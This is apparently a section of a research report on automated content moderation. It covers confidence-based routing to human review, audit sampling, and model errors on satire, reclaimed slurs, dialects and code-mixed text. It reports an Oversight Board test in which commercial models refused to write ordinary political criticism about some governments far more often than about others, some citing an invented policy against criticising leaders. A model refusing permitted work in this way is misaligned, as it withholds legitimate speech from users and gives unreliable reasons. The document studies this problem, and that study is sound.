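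Other recent evidence is more favourable to confidence scores. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on four moderation datasets and found that the models' uncertainty rose as annotators disagreed more. But when the models chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger ones were more confident than the smaller ones, so a high score from a larger model may not mean that any annotator would agree with its label.

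It is easier to show that models are less accurate on disputed posts than that they are less confident about them. Muhumuza, Agaba and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal, and found that 42.6% of the disagreement was on the border between hateful and offensive. Two of their models were right on about 80% of the posts that raters agreed on and about 58% of the rest. One of the models had an average confidence of 0.71 even when it made mistakes on that border.

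Some of that drop comes from the labels. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reproduced an older result on tweets with five raters each. F1, which combines precision and recall, fell from about 0.91 where the raters were unanimous to 0.62 where they split three to two. On a three-to-two split, a randomly chosen rater agrees with the majority only 60% of the time, so a model with a similar score may be reading the tweet about as well as a person does.

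Disagreement between models is another possible signal. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that different language models disagreed much more on texts that also divided people. A platform could run several models on a post and escalate it when their verdicts differ, although this multiplies the cost of every decision.

*Knowing When to Escalate* got a similar effect from one small model, GPT-5.4-Nano, by running it under five different instructions, which emphasised harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Software then compared the five verdicts and measured how similar the written reasons were. The test again was to find the most disputed quarter, this time among 1,000 comments from the hate-speech dataset on which Yadav's remedy had failed. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.61, and asking one version the same question ten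 times scored 0.64. Combining the verdicts with the similarity of the reasons scored 0.72, but this advantage disappeared when all five versions received the same instructions.

The five versions split three to two on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so disagreement alone was too common to determine which comments should go to human reviewers. The paper identifies 127 of these, where the versions gave similar reasons but different verdicts, as the best candidates for human review. People disagreed most about those comments, with an average disagreement of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average for the other 635 was only slightly lower, at 0.73. A platform that reviewed only the 127 would catch at most about half of the 250 most disputed comments.

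The paper's category for automatic decisions also looks doubtful. It contains comments on which at least four versions agreed for similar reasons, and human disagreement about them averaged 0.59. For comments on which the versions agreed for different reasons, the average was only 0.34. The first group had just 41 comments, so the difference may not appear in a larger sample, but a platform should check for it before leaving such posts to software. The researchers did not test the method with professional moderators.

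### What review by uncertainty leaves behind

Low confidence has a better record at finding a model's own mistakes. *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways to use a limited number of human reviews, sending reviewers either the comments with the highest toxicity scores, a common practice at the time, or those with scores nearest 0.5. The researchers trained their models on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on Wikipedia discussions and a million news comments. They simulated reviewers who never erred and who saw between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

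Choosing the uncertain comments for review gave better overall results, and on the Wikipedia comments it helped more than any change of model. It could raise the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points. When many comments were reviewed, however, choosing those with the highest toxicity scores eventually corrected more mistakes per review, probably because the models' wrongful flags outnumbered their misses. The models are old, and they were much worse at telling toxic comments from others on the unfamiliar news sites, where their AUROC fell from about 0.97 to 0.78.

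If reviewers are perfect, human review raises accuracy above that of any model alone by the share of posts reviewed multiplied by the share of those reviews that correct a mistake. Suppose a model is 96% accurate and people review 5% of its decisions, of which 40% turn out to be wrong. The reviews correct the decisions on 2% of all posts, raising accuracy to 98%. The remaining 2% are wrong decisions that nobody reviewed because the model's confidence was high.

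Those confident mistakes are more common for some groups than for others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied selective classifiers, which decline to decide when their confidence is low. Across five datasets of images and text, declining more often raised the average accuracy of the remaining decisions, but it helped much less for the groups on which the models had been least accurate. In one language task, when the model declined half the cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst, widening the gap from 12 points to 20. On Civil Comments, where the groups depended on whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned Christianity, accuracy for the worst group rose slightly at some confidence thresholds and fell at others.

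Reviewing posts with mid-range scores can help some groups more than others because a model's mistakes about different groups can fall at different points on the confidence scale. Human review catches mistakes scored near the middle first. When the mistakes about a group are scored near 0 or 1 instead, reviewers receive mostly correct decisions about that group and the mistakes stay in place. Jones and colleagues found disproportionately many confident mistakes in the worst-served groups.

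Surana (2026) repeated the exercise on Civil Comments in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*. When the model declined to classify the 30% of comments it was least certain about, its overall error rate on the rest fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. Comments that mentioned men or women had almost no extra errors left compared with comments that mentioned no identity group. For comments that mentioned white people, the gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to about 11, so the model still got many of them wrong while getting almost everything else right.

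Several of the remaining mistakes involved harmless or anti-racist remarks. The model gave "His skin is white like the Clintons" a 91% probability of toxicity, apparently because it had learned to treat the mention of an identity as evidence of abuse. Its scores looked well calibrated overall, with an average error of 0.013, but a platform that checked only that figure would miss the larger errors for comments about white people (0.087) and Jewish people (0.144).

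Surana tested two fixes, and neither worked well. Setting a separate threshold for each identity left the gap for comments about white people almost unchanged and widened the gap for comments about Muslims. The other fix was a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error, which Jones and colleagues had used to largely solve the problem. In Surana's test, it made the error rate rise as the model declined more comments, so the filter no longer worked. Surana used a small model of an older type, so larger models may behave differently. The test set also contained only 276 comments about white people and 83 about Jewish people.

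*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that limits the error rate for each group separately. The drawback is that the system declines to answer more often for groups on which the model makes more mistakes. In moderation, posts about those groups would go to human reviewers more often and might wait longer for a decision. The researchers tested the method on exam questions, not on moderation.

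### Routing by topic, speaker, language or keyword

A platform can also send posts to people whatever their score. A rule might require review before software removes a candidate's post during an election, or any post in a language for which the platform has too few labelled examples to check calibration. Meta's cross-check programme, which gave the Pakistani news outlet's video an extra review, uses a rule based on the speaker. Because such rules don't depend on the score, they can catch mistakes the model makes with high confidence. But they also send people many easy posts, and they work only for problems somebody anticipated. Rules based on the speaker also protect prominent accounts better than ordinary ones.

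The opposite approach is to identify the kinds of posts on which people trust the model and let it act only on those. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this conditional delegation in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. They recruited 240 crowdworkers and asked most of them to search a set of comments, look at the model's predictions and choose at least ten keywords for which those predictions seemed reliable. The system would then act on a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword and the model classified it as toxic. The others wrote plain keyword rules, under which the system would report every comment that contained a listed word. Volunteer moderators on Reddit write similar rules for the AutoModerator tool.

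On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the model's training data, conditional delegation had higher precision than either the model alone or plain keyword rules. Even a word as ordinary as "you" made a good rule, because the model could distinguish personal attacks from harmless uses. On Reddit comments, which were less like the training data, conditional delegation still improved on the model alone but did not beat plain keyword rules. Showing participants the words that the model relied on most often made their Reddit rules slightly worse, apparently because it led them to choose swear words that Reddit users also put in harmless comments.

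The Reddit data also show why a higher confidence threshold may not be enough. When the researchers accepted only scores above 0.93, precision reached 58%, so about 42% of the flags were wrong. They had earlier run a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, and the moderators asked them to turn it off because it flagged too many acceptable comments. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, but a new platform or community can still differ from the data engineers used to test a model. People who know the community can then judge where to trust the model, provided someone keeps testing their rules for doing so.

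### Random audits

Reviewing only low-confidence posts cannot show how often the software's high-confidence decisions are wrong, because reviewers never see them. Appeals reveal some wrongful removals, but many users do not appeal, and nobody appeals when a violating post stays up. User reports can reveal those posts, but only if someone sees them and chooses to complain. Only a random sample of all automatic decisions, chosen regardless of confidence score, gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

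Yadav's data show that a selected sample can give a misleading estimate of calibration. The model's average calibration error was 0.25 on the full set, which contains many contested comments, and 0.33 on the random sample. Recalibration has the same problem, because a platform that labels only the borderline posts it escalated has no evidence of how accurate the model is on posts it scores at 0.99.

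The number of posts an audit needs depends on the error rate and on how precise the estimate has to be. For an error rate p and a margin m, the usual formula at 95% confidence is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating an error rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes a sample of about 3,000 posts. The size of the platform hardly affects this number. At a minute per post, one person could review the sample in 50 hours. It would contain about 60 mistakes, enough to look for common patterns.

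Rarer mistakes require much larger samples. In the example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, software wrongly removes 9,900 posts and misses 10,000 violations. A random sample of 3,000 decisions would contain about three mistakes of each kind. Sampling removals separately is more efficient. About one removal in ten is wrong, so a sample of 3,000 would contain about 300 mistakes, enough to estimate the error rate to within roughly one percentage point. Among posts left up, only about one in 1,000 is a missed violation, and estimating that rate to within a quarter of its value would take about 60,000 posts. The platform also needs a separate sample for each language or group it wants to assess, because a good average can hide bad results for a small language or group.

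Auditors make mistakes too. If the true error rate is 2% and auditors are wrong about 5% of posts, they will appear to find an error rate of 6.8%, mostly because of their own mistakes. A second reviewer can check each case in which the auditor disagreed with the software, about 200 posts in a sample of 3,000. If the second reviewer is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, the estimate falls to about 2.1%. Neither reviewer should know the software's verdict, because automation bias would make them miss the software's confident errors, which the audit is meant to find. If the reviewers still disagree about a post, the auditors should record the disagreement rather than count the post as simply an error or a success.

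## What do models miss in satire, political criticism and local language?

Models misjudge satire, political criticism and local language in two ways. Sometimes the input lacks a fact needed for the decision, such as who is speaking, which event the post mocks or what a phrase means locally. In other cases, the input includes the fact but the model misreads it. Better models can reduce misreading, but even a much stronger model can only guess at a missing fact until the system supplies it.

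### Missing facts and misread facts

A platform can check whether a model misread a post or lacked a fact it needed by showing a knowledgeable reader exactly what the model received. If the reader reaches the right verdict, the model misread the post, but if the reader also has to guess, a fact is missing.

A model that lacks a fact it needs to classify posts can't reduce its errors below a certain rate, however capable it is. Suppose users post the same short sentence, which contains a slur against a group, 100 times in a day. In 70 cases a member of the group is greeting a friend, and in 30 an outsider is attacking the group. A model that sees only the sentence cannot tell these posts apart. If both kinds of error are equally bad, its best policy is to permit all 100 posts, and it will be wrong 30 times. A well-calibrated model would give each post a 0.30 probability of being an attack,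 which correctly signals doubt but doesn't show which 30 to remove.

| Missing fact | Example | Where the system could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A slur that members of the group use among themselves | The user's profile and earlier posts |
| What the post replies to | A sarcastic remark about "them", under a title that names the group | The title or the thread |
| Which event the post refers to | A parody of a speech given that morning | A news search |
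| What a phrase means locally | A protest slogan or a slang word | Training data in that dialect, or a local reader |

Local meaning is the only fact in the table that a model can learn from training. People in the area already know what a slogan means, and a model can learn it too if its training data contain enough examples. It can't learn from training who wrote a new post or what happened this morning. Collecting information about the speaker also has a drawback, because to know whether a user belongs to a group, a platform has to record or infer the user's ethnicity, religion or sexuality.

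### Satire and irony

In August 2023 a professional cartoonist from the Netherlands posted a drawing on Facebook of three Taliban men sitting on a car crusher, with a group of distressed women beneath it. One of the men presses a button to lower the crusher, which is connected to an "oppress-o-meter". The caption read "2 years of Taliban rule", followed by hashtags including "women" and "oppression". Meta removed the post under its rule on dangerous organisations, although that rule allows posts that condemn such groups. Meta restored it only after the cartoonist appealed to the Oversight Board and the Board raised the case, according to the Board's *Cartoon showing Taliban oppression against women*.

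The meter and the caption make the cartoonist's view plain, even to a reader who knows nothing about the artist, so the mistake did not come from missing information. The Board did not specify whether software or a person made it, but pointed to flaws in how Meta detects and interprets images associated with banned groups. A system that recognises Taliban fighters in a picture, but not the mockery of them, will confuse a cartoon like this with propaganda. The Board had already asked Meta for better procedures for satire, after an earlier case about the "two buttons" meme.

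Sarcastic text causes similar trouble, and recent language models make different mistakes than older classifiers. For *SarcasTraps*, Metin and Keküllüoğlu (2026) collected 479 entries from Ekşi Sözlük, a Turkish discussion site where users write short entries under a shared title. Three native speakers labelled each entry for hate speech and, separately, for sarcasm. Under the title "Do the Freemasons or the Jews rule the world?", one user answered that minibus and taxi drivers do, which is sarcastic but harmless. Under a title about a Syrian "invasion" of a beach, another user asked whether people so tired from war shouldn't enjoy the beach a little. The annotators labelled that entry as hate speech.

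The older classifiers, which the researchers had trained on Turkish hate speech, caught between 66% and 82% of hateful entries without sarcasm, but only 29% to 40% of those with it. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught 99% of the hateful entries without sarcasm and 82% of the sarcastic ones.

GPT-4.1 also flagged far more harmless sarcasm than the older classifiers did. Its precision fell from 83% on plain entries to 57% on sarcastic ones. The published scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 26% of the harmless plain entries (32 of 124) and 55% of the harmless sarcastic ones (59 of 107). By the same calculation, the older classifiers wrongly flagged 9% to 27% of the harmless sarcastic entries. A platform that replaced an older classifier with GPT-4.1 would therefore miss less hate speech but remove more harmless sarcasm.

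Many of the language models' false positives were sarcastic political comments and criticism. GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B both flagged 46 of the 107 harmless sarcastic entries. A system that sends posts to a human reviewer when two models disagree would not have caught those mistakes, because both models made them.

Most of these errors look like misreading, since the annotators judged the same short entries and agreed fairly well before discussing their differences. The annotators also knew the site and Turkish politics, so some of the errors may come from missing local knowledge. Metin and Keküllüoğlu searched titles likely to attract hate speech, so precision would be different on a platform's ordinary traffic. They did not test the leading models of late 2026.

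### Criticism of officials and quotation of extremists

Political criticism often uses violent language. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) lists several posts that the Board had previously ruled should stay up. One contained an Iranian protest slogan that literally wishes death on Ali Khamenei but that people often used to mean "down with Khamenei". Another expressed dislike of Japan's prime minister in figurative terms. A model can learn from enough Persian text that the slogan is usually rhetorical, but it would need other information to judge whether a particular user was planning an attack.

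Quotation causes a related problem. Someone who quotes an extremist to condemn him repeats words that a classifier has learned to associate with hate speech. The condemnation is usually in the post too, so a model that flags the post has misread it. A quotation without comment is harder to judge, because the reader may need to know whose account posted it.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, found this mistake among others. The researchers used 540,000 tweets in eight languages, posted on one day in September 2022 and each labelled by three trained native speakers. They tested several specialised classifiers and GPT-5.1, a much newer language model. GPT-5.1 found a high share of the hateful tweets, but only at very low precision, so most of the tweets it flagged were permitted.

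Detection was difficult partly because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Even a 1% false positive rate would produce more than three wrongful flags for each hateful tweet. The classifiers also mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful, with profane or aggressive language that did not target a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech without expressing it.

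The classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. A reviewer who read only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. The scores are useful for choosing which tweets people should review, but far too inaccurate for automatic removal.

### What refusals to write criticism show

The Oversight Board also tested whether language models would write political criticism themselves. In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of request to ten commercial models from six companies. Two kinds asked for criticism, one in a protest flyer and the other in a satirical limerick. The others asked for opinions or for writing that justified or joked about violence. Each request concerned a leader, an office, an institution or the government in one of ten places, and the Board repeated it five times.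 This produced 13,524 usable responses.

The models refused 34% of the requests for flyers and limericks about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. They refused 14% of the same requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Board sent the requests in English from an Australian internet address, so the restrictive countries' laws did not apply to the person asking.

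Refusal rates for the other requests did not differ significantly between the two groups. The models refused 41% of the requests for opinions about both groups, and more than 90% of the requests involving violence. The gap was therefore specific to criticism. Some refusals cited laws against insulting a monarch, and others cited a supposed general policy against criticising world leaders that the models did not apply to Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable evidence of the cause.

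The Board could not determine whether the gap came from the training data, later behavioral training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. Speech laws alone do not explain the pattern, since Taiwan has strong protections for free speech yet had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, above one of the restrictive countries. Models may also have learned to treat some subjects as sensitive because governments and newspapers argue about them so much.

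None of this measures moderation errors, so the 34% is not an estimate of how often language models would remove criticism of repressive governments. A moderation model receives a flyer that somebody else wrote and has to decide whether it breaks a given rule. A model might decline to write a limerick about the Thai king but correctly classify one as permitted, while another might write any limerick on request and then flag the same text as harassment.

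The result is still a good reason to test for that bias, because companies also use language models to moderate posts. If training has made a model more cautious about one king than another, the same caution could affect its verdicts. A platform could take several hundred permitted posts that criticise officials, change only the names and places, and compare the verdicts on each pair. It should also count how often the model declines to give a verdict, since the system then has to send the post to a person or apply a default action.

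Language models can classify text very accurately when the question is narrow and the answer is in the text. The Board used one to sort the responses into refusals and answers, with separate criteria for each kind of request. On 390 responses held out for testing, the model agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time.

### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is an insult that members of the targeted group use among themselves to express pride or friendship, as some Black speakers do with the n-word. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well models recognise this use. They took 300 English posts containing one of three slurs, which target women, gay men and Black people, and each post had been labelled by at least five members of the targeted group. The researchers compared the majority label with the verdicts of four general language models and four moderation systems,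 most of them from about 2024.

Agreement was close to random. Chance and Chang measured it with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, nearly every score was negative, and the highest was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post as reclaimed would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions to the models' instructions.

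WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers built it mainly to screen what people ask chatbots, so the test is weak evidence of how well it does that job. The result does show what can happen when a platform reuses such a tool for social media posts.

The researchers told the annotators to suppose that the author belonged to the group, but the models' basic instructions in the first round did not mention the author. This difference may explain some of the disagreement in that round. In the second round, the researchers told five of the models to make the same assumption and gave them definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. Three improved, and the other two, Llama 3 and WildChat, got worse.

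So knowing the speaker was not enough for every model. The experiment cannot show how much the information about the author helped, because the models received the definitions at the same time. A cleaner test would keep the definitions fixed and vary only the information about the author.

Another system, Google's ShieldGemma, was given an extra rule that reclaimed language is not a violation. Its F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mostly because it became more lenient. The probability it assigned to a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that adopted the rule would remove fewer friendly posts and probably miss more attacks.

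The definitions also changed how the models explained their verdicts. The models had described features of the post, such as emoji or affectionate wording, but once given the definitions, they repeated words from the instructions, like "camaraderie" and "pride". A fluent explanation that uses the rule's terms is therefore weak evidence that the model has understood the post.

Chance and Chang recommend human review for categories where the decision depends on the speaker's identity, though reviewers need that background too. The annotators often disagreed, so even a well-informed reviewer will not always match the majority. Meanings also change, and slang can change faster than a platform updates its models or definitions.

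### Dialects and languages with little training data

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, has studied moderation in several low-resource languages. CDT (2024) uses this term for languages that lack enough high-quality training data to build good automated systems. Such languages can still have many speakers. About 80 million people speak Kiswahili, and more than 100 million speak the Maghrebi Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia.

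Some words mean different things in different parts of the Maghreb. According to CDT, *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) found that the training data do not capture the variety of these dialects. EFF, summarizing CDT's work, writes that labelled examples in both Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili contain mistakes and inconsistencies, partly because companies hire few annotators who speak the languages. Changes in the languages add to the problem.

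If annotators who don't know a dialect label a harmless idiom as abuse, a model trained on their labels will learn the same mistake and may give the idiom a high abuse score. Recalibrating the model against the same labels would not reveal the error, because those labels contain it. The platform needs new labels from people who speak the dialect.

Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) surveyed 562 frequent social media users and interviewed moderators, users and company staff for *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a later comparison that also covered Tamil and Quechua. Companies often gave moderators posts in dialects other than their own, which led to many mistakes. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had found that platforms often left it unmoderated. Others disguised words with altered letters or emoji to avoid removal. These findings explain how errors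 arise, but a survey of users cannot establish how often.

EFF reports that documents leaked from Meta by the whistleblower Frances Haugen indicated that the company's terrorism detection wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the system's removals were wrong, since the figure would make little sense as a share of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure still circulates, but it describes software from about five years ago and is no guide to the accuracy of current language models.

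Newer tests still show large gaps between languages. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) uses short sentences in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, each aimed at one possible weakness. For example, two sentences might use similar words when only one is hateful. The researchers adapted an English test with help from translators and local experts, and dropped its questions about reclaimed slurs because they found no equivalents in these languages.

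Models performed worst on slang and also did poorly on counter-speech, in which someone quotes or answers hate speech to oppose it. For 13,579 of the test sentences, three native speakers agreed on the label and none marked the sentence as unnatural or needing more context. A model that mislabels one of these sentences has either misread it or never learned the local meaning. More training data in the language could help with both problems.

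In the test on Twitter posts, Tonneau and colleagues also found that automated detection was particularly poor in non-European languages. Yet it did worse in English than in several other European languages, so the amount of training data is not the only factor. Accuracy also affects how many moderators a platform needs. In a simulation where moderators read the highest-ranked tweets first, about 1,000 of them could prevent most of the engagement with hateful German tweets. A similar result for Arabic tweets required at least ten times as many, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the models ranked them less accurately.

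### The same post in mixed languages

Many people combine languages in one sentence (code-mixing), often with informal spelling. Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, tested whether this changes how a post is moderated even when its meaning stays the same. They took English examples already labelled for hate speech and used software to produce a mixed Tamil and English version of each. They checked 500 pairs by hand and discarded about a quarter of all pairs for poor quality or changed meaning. The final test had 3,017 examples in English, in mixed form and in Tamil alone.

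The researchers trained the classifier, multilingual BERT (an older and much smaller kind of language model), on the English examples. The system allowed posts that scored below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a person. The researchers chose these thresholds using 738 other English examples, to minimize reviews while allowing at most 5% of hateful posts and flagging at most 10% of permitted ones. They applied the same thresholds to all three versions.

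The system treated 26.5% of the examples differently when the text changed from English to mixed. It allowed the sentence "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English but flagged the mixed version. In Tamil alone, 55.7% of the examples received a different action than in English.

| Version and routing rule | Hateful posts allowed | Permitted posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
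|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed, two thresholds | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil, two thresholds | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |
| Mixed, review if confidence is low | 1.6% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Mixed, review if the versions disagree | 0.3% | 4.6% | 35.5% |

The fall in missed hate speech does not mean that the classifier understood mixed text better, because with the lower threshold at 0.031, even slight doubt sends a post to a person. Of the hateful posts that the system had wrongly allowed in English, 79% went to review in mixed form and 12% were flagged. About a third of the permitted posts that it had correctly allowed in English also went to review in mixed form.

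Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues then tried having the system process both the English and the mixed version of each post, keep the action if the two results agreed, and otherwise send the post to a person. Compared with the original thresholds, this cut wrongful flags on mixed text from 10.4% to 4.6% and missed hate speech from 1.1% to 0.3%. Reviewers would have to read 3,550 of every 10,000 mixed posts instead of 2,970. Sending posts to review whenever the model's confidence was low produced fewer wrongful flags, but it required 4,170 reviews and missed more hate speech.

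A live platform would not have the English original. It would have to translate each mixed post first, and a bad translation could create a false disagreement or hide a real one. The researchers did not test that step or estimate its cost. They also used software to write the mixed sentences, which may differ from what Tamil speakers post.

Both versions meant the same thing, so a person who reads Tamil and English would need no further facts to reach the same verdict on each. Better multilingual models could therefore remove much of this instability, though the experiment tested none of the leading language models of 2026. A platform can run the same paired test on its current model and set separate thresholds for mixed text if the two versions still lead to different actions. Otherwise, people who write in two languages will have their posts held for review about twice as often as people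 who write the same things in English.

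## Do human reviewers judge these posts better than models do?

The evidence does not show whether people judge borderline posts better or worse than the best current models. Professional reviewers clearly beat older models in a test on videos. In a test on rude posts, models agreed with moderators about as often as people agreed with each other. Few such tests assess borderline posts separately, and most treat another person's verdict as the correct answer.

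### A parody that a person removed

People can misjudge satire as badly as models do. In August 2024 a Facebook user posted a poster for the 1994 comedy *Dumb and Dumber*, altered to give the two actors the faces of Kamala Harris, then the Democratic candidate for US president, and her running mate Tim Walz. In the picture, the two pinch each other's nipples through their clothes. Meta removed the post under its rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings" and restored it only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board and the Board raised the case. The Board's *Summary Decision on Satirical Harris-Walz Image* calls the picture "commonplace" and "instantly recognizable" as satire.

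A Meta spokesperson blamed the removal on human error, according to Reuters' *Facebook should keep up satirical Harris-Walz nipple-pinching post, oversight board says* (2024). Meta also told the Board that it does not regard pinching a nipple through clothing as sexual activity. A reviewer who knew this knew enough to keep the post up. It is unclear from Meta's explanation whether software had flagged the picture first. If it had, the reviewer may have deferred to it.

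One case shows that human review can fail on an obvious parody, but it is not enough to measure an error rate. Measuring that requires people and models to judge the same posts.

### Users, software and professionals on the same comments

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared three sets of verdicts on real comments from AOL, a US news portal. OpenWeb, which provides AOL's comment system, showed ten comments to 863 registered users and asked whether each should stay up. Two comments came from each of five categories: violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (exposing someone's private details). Users saw only the text of each comment, without the article or the rest of the thread.

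Barnoy compared their 8,588 answers with what had happened to the comments on the live site. OpenWeb's software had either published each comment immediately and sent it to a moderator to check, or held it until a moderator approved it. A paid professional had then made the final decision to approve or block it.

| Who judged | Comments published | Agreement with users |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 66% of all answers | not applicable |
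| OpenWeb's software | 7 of 10 | 64.7% |
| Professional moderators | 5 of 10 | 54.3% |
| A rule that publishes everything | 10 of 10 | 66.1% |

Of the 863 users, 523 agreed more often with the software, 118 agreed more often with the professionals, and the rest agreed equally with both. But this is little evidence of the software's judgement. A rule that published every comment would have matched the users slightly better than the software did, as the last row of the table, calculated from the users' answers, shows. Much of the agreement arose because the software and the users were both lenient. After correction for chance, agreement with users was low for both the software and the professionals, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19 and 0.09 respectively.

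The software and the professionals made different decisions on four of the ten comments, including both hate speech examples. In three cases, the software published the comment, the professional blocked it, and most users would have left it up. In the fourth, the software held a hate speech comment that the professional approved, and users were almost evenly split.

The users' reasons suggest that many of them understood the comments as the professionals did but thought a comment had to be more toxic to justify removal. Users explained 35% of their answers in favour of publishing by saying that the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove, and another 38% by saying that it was not toxic at all. A professional who blocks such a comment may be applying OpenWeb's policy correctly while disagreeing with most of its users. Barnoy therefore treats none of the three as the correct answer.

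Ten comments are too few to compare the three on hate speech or doxxing in general, and OpenWeb chose them as typical examples, not as borderline ones. The software's verdict was also provisional, since a moderator would check every comment it published. OpenWeb ran the survey and paid some of the research expenses. The study doesn't show who makes fewer mistakes, but it does show that a platform must decide whose standard to use before it can count mistakes.

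### Tests with an answer key

Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, set a standard for judging posts and scored models against it. They used Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter that makes its posts and moderation labels public. They took 520 English posts that Bluesky had labelled as rude and 786 random posts without a label. More than 80% of the labels came at least a day after the post, so the researchers inferred that people had applied them. Two of the researchers then judged every post by Bluesky's published definition of rudeness.

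Any two of the human judges (Bluesky's moderators and the two researchers) agreed on 83% to 92% of the posts. Seven language models, including GPT-5 and three small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%. By this measure, a model can replace a moderator about as well as another person can.

The researchers also reported results for the posts on which all three human judges agreed. The models caught 95% to 98% of the rude posts in this group and correctly cleared 91% to 96% of the others. These figures leave out every post on which the judges disagreed, so they don't measure how models handle borderline cases. For GPT-5, the provider's safety filter blocked 136 of the 1,306 posts before the model could answer, and the researchers counted each block as a verdict of "rude". On intolerance and threats, the models almost never flagged a permitted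 post, but most missed more violations than they did for rudeness.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared newer models with Bluesky's whole moderation system, in which software applies labels such as nudity and self-harm, and people apply those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. The researchers judged 1,000 random posts themselves and found that 27 broke the rules. Bluesky had caught about 12% of the violations and flagged no permitted posts. Google's Gemini 3.5 caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others, while GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Gemini's F1 score was 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky.

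That comparison is weak evidence about the moderators' judgement, because Bluesky's moderators may never have seen most of the posts that the system missed. It mainly shows that a model can read every post, which a small team cannot do. It also shows the risk of letting the model act alone, since Gemini would have removed almost as many permitted posts as violating ones. Bluesky's detailed rules helped all the models, which flagged roughly half as many posts with those rules as with only the names and short descriptions of the labels.

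*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result for human reviewers. Professional reviewers and six models decided whether each of 1,500 short videos contained material that some advertisers avoid, such as alcohol, injuries or content for children. The reviewers had an F1 score of 0.98, and the best models reached 0.91. Levi and colleagues created this set of videos, which Bachar and colleagues later used to test routing.

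If those scores hold for the whole set, the reviewers made roughly 41 mistakes and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite made roughly 158. The reviewers cost $974 and the model $28, so using reviewers cost about $8 extra for each mistake avoided. The models' errors were often crude. Two models classified a video about a lawn-care company, titled "grass dealer", as drug content. One reviewer, however, failed to classify a video about a fictional serial killer as violent content, though every model did.

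The answer key somewhat favoured the reviewers because it came from their own team. A senior colleague checked a sample of their verdicts and corrected the ones that looked wrong. The models were also several generations behind those of late 2026. More importantly, spotting a bottle of beer takes much less interpretation than recognising a parody. Two trained people will nearly always agree about the beer, but the human judges on Bluesky disagreed about rudeness in at least one post in twelve.

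### Meta and TikTok replace their reviewers

Platforms are shifting review work to AI before better evidence is available. In 2025, Meta wrote that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas" (quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would deploy more advanced systems "over the next few years" and rely less on the outside firms that employ many of its reviewers. The new systems would handle repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their methods.

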